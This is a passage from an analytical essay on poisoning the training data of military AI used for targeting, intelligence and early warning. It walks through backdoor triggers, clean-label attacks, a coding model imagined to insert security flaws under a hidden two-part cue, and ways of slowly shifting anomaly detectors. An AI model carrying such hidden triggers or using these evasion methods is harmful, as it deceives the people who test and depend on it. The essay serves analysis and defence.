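# Training data poisoning of military AI: hidden flaws that may appear only in a crisis

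## What data poisoning is and how it could reach military AI

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model's training data so that the model learns something false or harmful. It can happen when developers first train a model, or later during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing such attacks to the research literature. Because the fault enters through the data, an attacker does not need to break into the finished system or alter its code.

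Data poisoning is a particular worry for armed forces because a military model may run for years in exercises and routine surveillance before lives depend on it in a war, and an adversary who planted a flaw would want it to stay hidden until then. A flaw that has no visible effect until certain conditions occur is a latent failure, whether somebody planted it or it arose by accident. RAND (2020), an American policy research institute, reported in a paper on AI and strategic stability that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI, for example by poisoning its training data.

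### How a model learns from labelled examples

Suppose an army wants software for automatic target recognition, which finds and classifies military objects in images, radar returns or other sensor data. It collects 10,000 overhead photographs, and people attach one label to each: 5,000 show civilian trucks, 4,500 show tanks and 500 show mobile missile launchers. The developers train on 8,000 of these and hold back 2,000, in the same proportions, for testing. (The dataset is invented, as are all the figures attached to it below.)

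The model begins as a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which turns the pixels of a photograph into a guess about the vehicle. Training software compares each guess with the label, computes a penalty that grows with the error, and nudges the parameters in whichever direction lowers the average penalty. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

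as small as possible, where x_i is a photograph, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the model's guess, ℓ the penalty and n the number of examples, here 8,000. Nothing in the formula refers to the actual vehicle on the ground. If a label is wrong, the wrong answer earns the low penalty, and the parameters move towards it.

An attacker who controls a share ε of the examples therefore controls a share of the quantity that training minimises:

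L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poison(θ)

Training reduces the model's error on benign and poisoned samples at the same time. A small model might have to accept more error on one to reduce it on the other, but Zhao and colleagues point out that deep neural networks have enough spare capacity to memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on benign ones.

### Four ways to corrupt one dataset

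The crudest attack, which researchers call an untargeted or availability attack, lowers the model's accuracy on everything. The attacker changes labels at random, so that some tanks are labeled as trucks and some trucks as launchers. Enough wrong labels make the model unreliable. Testing the model on the 2,000 held-back photographs will expose the attack, as long as those photographs are labeled correctly. The attack wastes the army's time and money, but it is a poor way to prepare a wartime surprise because nobody would field the model.

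Poisoning aimed at one class of object is harder to notice. Suppose the attacker relabels the 400 launchers in the training set as civilian trucks and leaves the tanks and trucks alone. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives a similar example, in which mislabelled enemy vehicles cause a drone-image system to under-report threats. If the resulting model misses every launcher but gets everything else right, it scores 1,900 out of 2,000 on the held-back photographs, or 95%, which could pass for a good result. A breakdown by class would reveal the fault at once, because it would show that the model found none of the 100 launchers. But developers often split one collection of photographs into training and test sets. If the attacker changed the labels before the split, the 100 test launchers are also labelled "civilian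 truck", so the model's answers match every label and it scores 100%.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger, which might be a visual mark, a phrase or a signal pattern. In the vehicle dataset, the attacker swaps in 80 photographs, 1% of the training set, that show tanks and launchers with a white triangle on the roof and are labelled "civilian truck". The model learns to recognise vehicles normally, but also learns to label those with the triangle as trucks. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. It might be 97%, the same as for an unpoisoned model, because no test photograph contains a triangle. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If the model labels 96 of 100 marked tanks as trucks, the rate is 96%.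 An army that doesn't test the model on tanks with white triangles will measure only clean accuracy, and the attacker can choose when to paint the triangle on real vehicles.

A careful person checking those 80 photographs would still spot tanks with the wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example has a label that looks correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack. One version, feature collision, exploits the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a neural network computes from each picture before choosing a class. The attacker slightly alters the pixels in a photograph of a civilian truck. A person still sees a truck, and the picture is still labeled "truck", but its internal representation is now close to that of a particular launcher. Training then expands the range of representations that the model classifies as "truck" to include the altered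 picture, and the launcher falls within that range too. This method is harder for the attacker, who has to know or guess how the future model will represent images. "Clean-label" refers only to the disguise, which attackers can use to target one class or to hide a backdoor.

Some latent failures are accidental. If the army took all 10,000 photographs in summer, the model may miss launchers under snow. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. To an analyst using the model in January, this failure would look much the same as that of a model poisoned to ignore launchers in snow.

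### Attacks on the finished system

In an evasion attack, the adversary deceives a trained model through its input, without tampering with its training. A launcher crew might drape its vehicle in a pattern that confuses a model trained on clean data. From the outside this can look like a backdoor, since in both cases a marking on a vehicle produces a wrong answer. But a backdoor also requires someone to corrupt the training data, often years before the trigger is displayed. Evasion exploits weaknesses that remain after training on clean data, so a search of that data for tampering would find nothing.

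Planting false documents for a system to look up differs from poisoning its training data. Many language models search a collection of texts before they answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. A forged report in that collection can corrupt the answer without changing the model's parameters, and deleting the report removes the fault. The Pentagon's version of Google's Gemini is exposed in this way. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, it checks its answers against cached Google search results, and some service members worried that those results could compromise the integrity of its data.

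Definitions differ on whether poisoned retrieval counts as data poisoning. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, class it instead as a form of prompt injection, which means smuggling instructions or content into what a model reads. Hershkovitz also counts the manipulation of "upstream knowledge repositories" as poisoning. The narrower definition better suits the question of hidden wartime flaws, because only a change made through training stays in the model after someone has cleaned up the documents. But Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that many organisations periodically fine-tune their models on data gathered in operation. If so, a forged document that a system retrieves this year may become a training example next year.

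### Intelligence analysis

Much of the AI in intelligence work is decision-support software, which gathers and ranks information for a commander or analyst, who makes the decision. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that militaries and intelligence services exclusively control some of the data these systems use, such as sensor returns, intercepted signals and reports from human sources, but have a reason to add commercial and open-source material because the systems generally work better with more data.

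Language models bring in far more outside text through their original training. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, is open to some 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. More than 1.7 million people have used the portal, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. All three models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, and officials describe ChatGPT's work as planning, policy, logistics and administration. This is evidence that the portal is very widely used, but not that its models write secret assessments.

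Anthropic's Claude is missing from the portal because of a dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Vincent traces the dispute to contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and nobody in that account alleges corrupted data. In August, a federal judge ruled the designation illegal.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) examines foundation models, which companies train for general use on huge amounts of public and private data and militaries then adapt. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get material into that data, and researchers have demonstrated ways of placing chosen examples in public datasets. The people who write, select and rate training examples for the companies could also alter what a model learns, since their scores shape its later behaviour. Khlaaf and colleagues mainly object to the lack of traceability,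 which overlaps with provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. Military and safety-critical engineering normally requires such a record for every component. Nobody can produce a full one for a commercial language model, and Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models. They also quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who had advised against commercial models for operational use, a position the department has since reversed.

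Separate models would block poisoning through the public web but would be somewhat less capable. They would not stop an insider, or a deceptive source whose reports are archived as genuine. Such systems can also fail without being poisoned. In spring 2026, a false AI-assisted intelligence report almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship said to be carrying nuclear components. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* cites the case as an example of unreliability and does not suggest tampering.

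### Targeting

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the most prominent targeting system now in use. It began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. It now analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding.

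Use of Maven grew quickly during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes one Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, and another who said it had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are the department's own figures, from officials promoting the system. If accurate, the strike total averages about 340 targets a day. Palantir maintains that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Their review can prevent a strike on a misclassified truck, but how reliably it does so depends on how long each person has to look, which cannot be determined from the totals. Review is less effective against the opposite error, because a person checking the system's proposed targets will not see a launcher that it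 classified as civilian traffic.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that developers trained Maven's vision software on millions of labelled images and that, according to Palantir, Maven draws on more than 150 data sources. Soldiers, contractors or subcontractors have to produce those labels, and any of them could mislabel images on purpose. Hershkovitz lists insiders, outsourced labelling and public pre-trained models among the main routes for poisoning. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded network on military photographs can inherit a backdoor that its original author built in. That author can also skip the data and edit the model's parameters directly, which Hershkovitz calls model poisoning. Reuters reported that Maven used Claude, so the provenance problem of commercial language models also affects targeting.

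When a military trains a model on commercial satellite images, the vendor and anyone who has broken into the vendor's systems can also handle the data. Simulated images give the simulator's maker the same access. Khlaaf and colleagues mention a proposal to use images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. A model trained that way would learn about vehicles partly from DALL-E's own training data.

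A military's own sensors are in one respect the safest source of training data. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's audience that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, a rule that shuts out many potential intruders. But an adversary can still alter what the sensors record. Executive Gov, a trade publication, cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles look in the images that later train a target-recognition system. An enemy who did this by painting its own vehicles would need no access to any American network. But it would have little control over which images the analysts kept and how they labelled them, so the method better suits an adversary who can wait for results than one who needs a precise effect.

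### Early warning

An early warning system consists of the sensors, software and staff meant to detect an attack, or preparations for one, in time to respond. Governments publish little about the data used to train the AI in these systems, so the poisoning routes described here are inferences from what the task requires.

A model that recognises preparations for war needs examples of them, but real examples are scarce, and there are none of a nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to rely on simulations, records of test launches, and sensor data from past exercises and crises. Whoever writes the simulations would therefore have unusual influence over the model. A contractor who left out one kind of launch, or gave it the wrong signature, would leave the model unable to recognise it. An adversary could also influence the training data, because it decides what its own exercises look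 like. If a state moved its launchers to the border every autumn and then sent them home, it would supply years of examples, all correctly labelled as harmless, of the same movement it might one day make to prepare for a real attack.

Testing is weaker for early warning models than for the other two kinds of system. Engineers can photograph a tank and check the model's answer, but they cannot stage the attack that an early warning model exists to detect, so they test on simulated attacks. If the same simulator produced the training data, the tests may miss the poisoning, as they may when training and test photographs come from a single pile. There may also be little time to catch a mistake. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that even non-nuclear uses of military AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker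 towards acting.

### The absence of a confirmed military case

As of October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military model in service. Writing on the subject does not always make this clear. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but his four real-world cases are all civilian: a chatbot, public datasets, a propaganda network and a piece of medical research. He also says that attacks on the training stages of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. Executive Gov says adversaries are actively looking for ways to compromise defence AI, but its article names no incident and advertises a conference on the subject.

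The lack of public reports is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody has tried to poison a military model, but a successful attack could also go unnoticed, because a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared causes no accident to investigate. A military that did find poison in a targeting model would have good reasons to keep the discovery secret. Even a visible failure might not show whether poisoning was the cause. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office, studies how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. One of its findings, summarised in RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, is that a deliberate attack is difficult to tell from an ordinary malfunction. The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences.

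With no case to examine, we have to judge each claim by the kind of evidence behind it. Researchers can show by experiment that a trigger works on a particular model after they have inserted the poison themselves. Such an experiment doesn't establish whether a foreign intelligence service could get poison into a guarded dataset, or whether it would bother when older methods of deception are available. Attacks that work in the laboratory can be far less practical in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) noted that the academic literature made most of the Pentagon's AI appear to be in constant danger. When they examined attacks designed to hide objects from such systems, they judged many of them infeasible in practice because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the target and a kind of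 access that did not realistically exist.

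## Strategic theory: Christopher Whyte's 2020 analysis

Christopher Whyte, who studies cyber conflict at Virginia Commonwealth University, took up data poisoning when it was still new to writing on national security. He first made his argument in *Problems of Poison* (Whyte, 2020), written for the International Conference on Cyber Conflict in Estonia. The organisers, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cancelled the May meeting because of the pandemic but still published the peer-reviewed papers (CCDCOE, *12th International Conference on Cyber Conflict. 20/20 Vision*, 2020). That winter he published an expanded version, *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects* (Whyte, 2020), in a journal of the US Air Force's Air University.

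Both papers start with computer networks and then extend to the rest of defence. Whyte asked how the rivalry between states online changes once attackers and defenders both rely on machine learning. Targeting and early warning are minor parts of the argument, discussed as places where an operation in a network might have its real effect.

### Attacks on the defender's AI

Whyte uses the phrase "cyber artificial intelligence attack", adapted from a 2019 study by Marcus Comiter, to mean an operation against the AI that guards or serves a system. A single successful attack that changes how a model behaves can affect everything that depends on the model.

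Whyte divides these operations into poisoning attacks and input attacks, his term for evasion attacks on a finished model. He compares an input attack to warfare against an enemy's command and control, because the attacker partly decides what the system will conclude.

Whyte's main illustration is an imagined rerun of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in which the defenders use AI to monitor their internal network. The malware would first have to weaken that defence without being detected. A human agent in the plant might help with an input attack, for instance by sticking tape on computer monitors so that the security cameras' software classifies the screens as always on. The cameras would then raise no alarm when the malware switched on a machine during a quiet period. In the slower poisoning attack, the malware would gradually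 increase traffic to certain machines outside peak hours until the defending model treated the extra traffic as normal.

Whyte gives no figures, but an invented example shows why the gradual increase matters. Suppose the defending software keeps a running average b of nightly connections to a machine, and each night updates it with that night's count x:

b_new = 0.9b + 0.1x

The detector raises an alarm when the night's count, x, exceeds 1.5 times the running average, b. The usual count is 100. If the malware jumps straight to 1,000, the alarm goes off on the first night. If the traffic instead grows by 4% a night, the average rises too. Once both are growing at the same rate, 1.04b = 0.9b + 0.1x, which gives x = 1.4b, just under the alarm level. After 59 nights the count has passed 1,000 without setting off the alarm.

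The trick depends on a model that keeps learning after installation and has no fixed baseline. A defender who also compared the count with a log from the month of installation would see a tenfold rise. So the example describes a real weakness of adaptive defences, but it is fairly easy to guard against once somebody has thought of it.

The poisoned model at Natanz is also very different from a hidden wartime flaw because it has no trigger. It becomes more tolerant of one kind of traffic at all times. Whyte uses the word "backdoor" loosely, for any opening that poisoning creates for later action. He comes closer to the stricter meaning in a single sentence, where he suggests that an attacker might get a system to fail, or to start some useful process, when a certain action occurs, such as a diagnostic scan.

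### Decoys that skew the data

In the article's most useful passage for military AI, Whyte points out that an adversary could distort NATO's analysis by fielding decoy vehicles during manoeuvres, which would mislead the alliance about the normal size and spread of the adversary's forces. He thinks this would be as easy as tampering with training data through a network. He concludes that cyber conflict is only one part of the poisoning problem and that AI's effects on it are not unique.

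When a satellite photographs an inflatable tank and an analyst labels it "tank", the image is real and the label is an honest mistake. Defenders could therefore have a perfect record of where each image came from and who handled it, and they would find nothing suspicious. If a corrupt contractor had mislabelled the pictures, the records would at least include the culprit.

"As easily" is a bold claim, however, and Whyte does not defend it. Decoys cost money, take soldiers to move and have to fool several kinds of sensor. Armies have used them for centuries anyway because they also mislead human observers. This may be the better argument for taking the method seriously, since a state that already practises deception on manoeuvres could corrupt a model unintentionally.

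### Why poisoning is hard for American cyber strategy to handle

The strategic half of the article tests an American doctrine called persistent engagement. US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, announced it in 2018. Earlier policy had relied on deterrence and negotiated rules of conduct. Under the new doctrine, American operators continuously contest adversaries in networks outside the United States, a practice called defending forward. They hope to stop attacks near their source and make them harder to carry out.

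Whyte traces the doctrine largely to Fischerkeller and Harknett, two scholars who had worked with the command. In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018), they argued that states cannot avoid constant contact in cyberspace and had already settled into an "agreed competition", a phrase adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "agreed battle". In this competition, states spy, steal and disrupt, but keep the effects below those of an armed attack. They sign no agreement on the limits, and each side works them out by watching how the other behaves.

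Whyte's first objection is that a doctrine designed to influence behaviour in cyberspace may fail because it misreads an adversary's motive for being there. States will build and run AI mainly through cyberspace, and AI will spread through most functions of defence. A state that can reach an adversary's models through a network therefore has a reason to enter it even when nothing in the network itself interests that state. The intruder may want to change how the adversary judges risk, deploys its forces or spends its money.

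Investigators who discover an intruder can also rarely tell at that stage whether he is spying or preparing an attack. AI adds the possibility that he is interfering with a model, which Whyte thinks may look even less aggressive than espionage. In the Natanz story, the defenders would see only a little more traffic at night, and in the case of manoeuvres they would see what looked like an ordinary exercise.

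As Whyte reads it, persistent engagement sets espionage apart as acceptable behaviour. That distinction is workable as long as spies only take information, but it becomes much harder to maintain if an intrusion that looks like spying can corrupt a state's knowledge of its own situation. Strategists would then have to announce, or show by their actions, where espionage ends and poisoning begins.

Whyte writes that the doctrine has "no concrete method of communication other than conflict actions themselves". Suppose an American team enters a foreign laboratory's network and copies a training dataset, only to learn what the model can do. A team sent to alter the dataset would leave many of the same traces. The laboratory's government would have only those traces to judge by, and no agreed channel for asking the United States what the team was sent to do.

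Whyte also doubts that the doctrine will wear its opponents down. He builds on Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, who described persistent engagement as a bet on negative feedback, in which American operations make aggression more burdensome and so reduce it. If the burden is too light to matter, each operation may instead provoke another. AI could lighten that burden by making attack infrastructure cheaper to rebuild. An adversary might even welcome the exchanges, because they would give it real American operations to train its defences on and a chance to display misleading habits for American analysts to learn.

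### Teaching the adversary

Whyte calls the next difficulty the learning problem. Every operation meant to shape an adversary's behaviour also shows the adversary how the United States operates. He compares the process to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces forgeries, another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. A foreign cyber force with good learning systems would similarly learn from American pressure which actions bring a response, and look for others that don't.

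If that is right, a drop in hostile incidents is hard to interpret. The adversary may have accepted the limits, or it may have moved to a route nobody is watching. Whyte thinks simple counts of major incidents would be almost the only measure left. In the abstract of his conference paper, he already mentions the measurement problems that AI poses for the doctrine.

But the comparison leaves out that American operators would also learn from the responses, and Whyte gives little reason to suppose the adversary would gain more from the exchange. A generative adversarial network also gets millions of rounds with a clear score after each one, while states get far fewer and often don't know who won.

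### Cascades and the 2010 flash crash

Whyte's last worry is that automated systems might react to one another faster than people could intervene. His example is the stock market fall of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points in 36 minutes and then rebounded within hours. He values the fall at a trillion dollars. He writes that researchers have not agreed on a definitive cause, but the usual explanation is that automated selling programs reacted to an abnormally large sale, which many people believe was made by mistake.

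Whyte suggests that something similar might happen between two AI systems in a network, or between an AI and simpler automated defences. This could shut down critical infrastructure, or set off a burst of counter-attacks large enough for a government to respond outside cyberspace. He acknowledges that automated exchanges tend to stop eventually, because programmers build in kill switches and conditions that end a process. He leaves the proper study of cascades to others.

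The flash crash is a good analogy for the speed of escalation but a poor one for most other things. It shows that programs that each follow sensible rules can produce a result nobody wanted. It doesn't show how often rival cyber systems would get into such a loop, since they don't all trade in one market. Prices can also recover in an afternoon, while a wrecked generator can't. The link to poisoning has to be inferred. A corrupted model could supply the first false signal, but Whyte doesn't trace the steps from the planted data to the runaway exchange.

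### What he recommended

Because of the cascade problem, Whyte's firmest recommendation is that planners should not write strategies like persistent engagement into fixed procedure or code, since this would invite a range of flash crashes. He argues that people should remain in control at critical moments. He adds that the "human in the loop" cannot be a single officer at Cyber Command, and should include those responsible for other areas of defence, whose systems may be affected.

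He also wants defence organisations to think harder about when to trust their AI. Some corruption will come from developers building their own assumptions into the code, and he expects human checks to help against that as well as against sabotage. More broadly, he wants strategists to study what an adversary hopes to achieve in every domain, because an analyst who looks only for motives within cyberspace would miss an operation meant to move an army.

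On technical defences Whyte was fairly hopeful. He called it "disingenuous" to treat poisoning as insurmountable, and named several promising methods:

- Developers could sign data as safe, using watermarks or a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter unnoticed).
- They could fit the model to selected subsets of the data, which would reduce its dependence on any one collection.
- They could add controlled disturbances to the data to blunt an attack.

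His sources support these ideas unevenly. For signing, he cites *Poison Frogs!*, by Shafahi and colleagues, which describes how to carry out clean-label attacks. Its watermark is a faint image that makes the poison work better. For subsets, he cites work by Jagielski and colleagues that does propose a defence, but for regression models, which predict a number. For the third idea, he cites a paper on a different threat, in which someone steals a model by copying its answers. Later tests are a better guide to how such defences perform.

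A signature can prove that nobody has changed a photograph since an analyst approved it, but it cannot reveal that the photograph shows a decoy. Whyte himself expected problems with scale, because global IT systems are too varied for uniform protection and companies prefer to ship proprietary products quickly.

### How far the argument holds

Whyte reasons by analogy and offers no data of his own. His real cases are Stuxnet, the flash crash and Trickbot, financial malware that selected its victims with unusual care. None of them involved poisoning, and he acknowledges that Trickbot's programmers set its careful behaviour by hand, without the AI techniques he has in mind. Whyte establishes that a state could have a motive to poison military AI and that American doctrine would struggle with the result. He cannot settle by analogy whether any state has tried, or could get the access it needed.

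The argument about motive also assumes that poisoning benefits the attacker. An attacker who distorts NATO's picture of normal manoeuvres can't be sure which way NATO will err. It might become complacent, or overestimate the threat and send reinforcements. States accept this uncertainty in ordinary deception, but there they can usually watch how the victim reacts and adjust their approach. The effects of a corrupted model may be invisible from outside for years.

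At the tactical level, Whyte expects AI to help defenders about as much as attackers. He repeated the point the following year in an interview for the European Science-Media Hub, *A scientist's opinion*, where he described the two sides as improving in tandem. But he thinks offence dominates in cyberspace when the target is valuable enough, and targeting and early-warning systems are among the most valuable targets. The balance he expects across cyberspace as a whole therefore offers little reassurance about these systems.

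Whyte says very little about flaws that appear only in a crisis. His sentence about a system that fails at a chosen moment uses the example of a diagnostic scan, which is routine peacetime maintenance. A theory of crisis-only failure would have to explain why an attacker would wait, how the flaw would survive retraining, and how the attacker would know that it still worked. Later writers on dormant poisoning had to answer those questions, but Whyte did not, because he was writing about continuous competition, in which corrupted judgement helps the attacker a little every day.

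### Hoffman's account of early intrusion

Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and published a few months after Whyte's analysis, deals more directly with crises. Hoffman covers a narrower subject than Whyte, machine learning in network defence, and states his assumptions more explicitly. His worst case assumes that leading states such as the United States and China will get automated defences to work at scale, and that the known weaknesses of machine learning will persist.

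Hoffman's central claim is that an attacker may do better to get in while developers are still building a military model, and either steal the training data or sabotage the model, than to probe it once it is finished. To fool a model reliably, an attacker needs to know how it works. Outsiders can study a commercial product, as the security firm Skylight did with an antivirus program from Cylance. Skylight found that attaching certain strings of characters to malicious files made the program pass 84% of a sample of 384 as harmless. (Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal and said it had fixed the flaw.) Outsiders can't study a secret military model this way, and repeated probing might alert its owners.

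On sabotage, Hoffman cites an experiment in which researchers altered 1% of the training data for a malware detector. The detector then let through malicious files with a chosen set of features 97% of the time. He adds that a backdoor in a widely used pre-trained model might let one operation reach many targets. He also considers a scenario very like Whyte's Natanz example, in which an intruder gradually gets a working detector to classify his activity as normal. He thinks this is possible but expects competent defenders to look out for it, and he regards the development process as the easier target.

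Defenders also have a reason to break into a rival's network early. Engineers cannot patch a flawed model like ordinary software. They have to retrain it, and retraining against one deception may expose it to another. Hoffman cites Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 defences that earlier work had found effective. If no defence covers everything, a state will want to know which attack its main rival is preparing, and the best place to find out is the rival's network. So both sides break in early, and each will see the other's intrusion as preparation for an attack.

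This could quickly become dangerous in a crisis. A government might discover that someone entered its training network eight months earlier, and have no fast way to tell whether the intruder copied the model, found a weakness or planted one. Hoffman argues that a state in this position may fear the worst and escalate. The intruder is also under pressure, because the next round of retraining might remove any advantage he has, so he may prefer to use it before then.

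Whyte's article has no equivalent of this argument. But the danger in Hoffman's scenario comes from suspicion and haste, so it would be just as great if the intruder had planted nothing, and a flaw that nobody discovered would cause no panic. Hoffman also doesn't address the separate problem of how an attacker might keep a flaw hidden through years of peace and have it work in war.

He does supply a condition that Whyte lacks. If researchers learn to build models that are hard to fool once deployed, attackers will have more reason to attempt long-term poisoning during development. If models stay easy to fool, early sabotage isn't worth the trouble because attackers can wait and deceive the finished product.

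Hoffman's technical evidence is stronger than Whyte's because he cites experiments and a commercial product. Like Whyte, he is speculating about how states behave, as he acknowledges, and he notes that real cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. His closest example of real poisoning is a 2015 allegation that the security company Kaspersky had uploaded fake malware samples to a shared database so that rival products would flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied it. Even if true, this would be commercial sabotage, which is weak evidence about what armed forces do.

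Like Whyte, he advises caution about American operations, but he puts more weight on talking to adversaries. He recommends that governments explain their intentions to one another and explore mutual restraint on the most destabilising attacks against machine learning. That would give persistent engagement the separate channel that Whyte found missing.

### The reply from persistent engagement

Fischerkeller and Harknett wrote before Whyte published, and about cyber operations in general, but their reasoning can be used to answer him. They distinguish interaction from escalation and argue that more activity in networks need not bring war closer. A cyber war would probably be long and expensive and bring few lasting gains. A state whose operation had the effects of an armed attack would also give its victim grounds to respond with conventional weapons, in self-defence under Article 51 of the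 UN Charter. They cite a study of a decade of cyber disputes in which rivals mostly held back. So they could accept Whyte's claim that AI gives states new motives to intrude and still expect the competition to stay within bounds.

Fischerkeller (2018), in *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, answers the question about signals by drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued during the Cold War that enemies can settle limits without trust or formal talks because both want to avoid a war that neither intends. They act, watch the response and converge on boundaries that each can recognise. On this view, the strategy is meant to work with no channel of communication except the operations themselves. Fischerkeller concedes, however, that Washington would have to give more policy guidance for the process to succeed.

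In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) deny that the United States has accepted all conduct below the threshold of armed attack. They say it has not agreed to China's theft of intellectual property and personal data, Russia's interference in American elections or North Korea's exploitation of the SWIFT banking system. They argue that states have tacitly settled the outer limits of competition but are still working out what is acceptable within them. Rivals could gradually reach an understanding about poisoning too.

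This is a reasonable answer for poisoning that the victim discovers. The victim can expose the operation or retaliate in kind, and the attacker can draw conclusions from the response. It works much less well for poisoning that stays hidden, because tacit bargaining depends on moves that both sides can see, and an attacker who plants a flaw for use in war tries to give no sign of it. The record of restraint is not much help either, because it comes from years when few armed forces depended on AI, and the campaigns that Fischerkeller and Harknett describe consist largely of theft and political interference.

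A further difficulty is that they define the upper limit of agreed competition by effects, and a dormant flaw in a targeting model has none. By their test, the flaw would count as ordinary competition when it was planted and while it lay unused, but it could then contribute to many deaths in the first hour of a war. They do acknowledge risks of this general kind in their 2019 essay. Uncertainty about which operations are acceptable could lead to unintended escalation, and a state that believes it is losing power to its rivals has more reason to escalate on purpose. A government that learned its early warning system had been unreliable for years could both face that uncertainty and believe it was losing power.

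## Mathematical arguments: why peacetime tests can miss a planted flaw

Whyte and Hoffman left open how a flaw could stay hidden through years of peace and still work in war. Part of the answer is that engineers test a model on the inputs they have, and war produces new ones. Simple calculations can show that a flaw could survive peacetime testing and how much damage it would then do, but not how likely it is that anyone has planted one, because that depends on an adversary's access and intentions.

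### How a flaw stays hidden

An attacker can choose a trigger that does not appear before the war. Hershkovitz suggests a pattern on enemy vehicles, sensor conditions that occur only during mobilisation, a prompt that operators type only for a certain mission, or a kind of radio interference found only in combat. Armies also mobilise and jam radios in exercises, so his claim that such triggers never arise in peacetime is too strong. A painted pattern is probably the attacker's safest choice because he can keep it off his vehicles until the first day of the war. With the other triggers, he has to predict, perhaps years ahead, what the model will receive in wartime, and the backdoor stays inactive if he guesses wrong.

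A backdoor can also require two cues at once. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws only when it detects both American software and a second cue, such as a company's name, that the developer's tests would lack. If each of two unrelated cues appears in one test input in 1,000, both appear in one in a million. Requiring a second cue also makes the backdoor harder to trigger, because both cues have to reach the model intact when the attacker needs them.

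An attacker can plant a flaw without a trigger by corrupting the training data for a class of object that is rare outside war. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 photographs, five show a launcher raised to fire. A sound model recognises 95% of such launchers and a sabotaged one only 60%, so the sabotaged model makes on average about two more errors in the whole test. Breaking the results down by class doesn't help much with so few examples. The sound model would score four out of five 20% of the time and the sabotaged one 26% of the time, so a tester who saw that score would learn almost nothing about whether the model was sabotaged.

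A flaw can also last because nobody can check the model's answers against the truth. Testers know what their photographs show, but an analyst looking at a foreign airfield often has no other way to find out what is there. Hershkovitz thinks a poisoned classifier used in satellite surveillance could run unchecked for months. He goes too far in ruling out checks by other sensors, since ground radars and telescopes also track objects in orbit. But a second sensor is a real check only if its software was trained on different data.

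The fourth possibility is that an adversary slowly shifts what the model treats as normal, as in Whyte's Natanz story. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a simple detector that stores the average of its last n observations and raises an alarm at anything further than a distance r from that average. The attacker can add observations but can't alter existing ones. His best move is to place each new observation just inside the alarm boundary, in the direction he wants the average to go. If the detector makes room by removing an observation equal to the average, the average moves by r/n. With n = 1,000, moving the average by five times r takes 5,000 malicious observations.

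A detector that never discards old observations is much harder to shift, because each new observation counts for less than the one before. After i malicious observations, the average has moved by about r · ln(1 + i/n), so the same shift takes roughly 147,000 observations. But such a detector also adjusts very slowly to legitimate change.

Kloft and Laskov found a better protection in innocent data, which pull the average back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the observations and the detector accepts all the innocent ones, the two forces balance when the average has moved by

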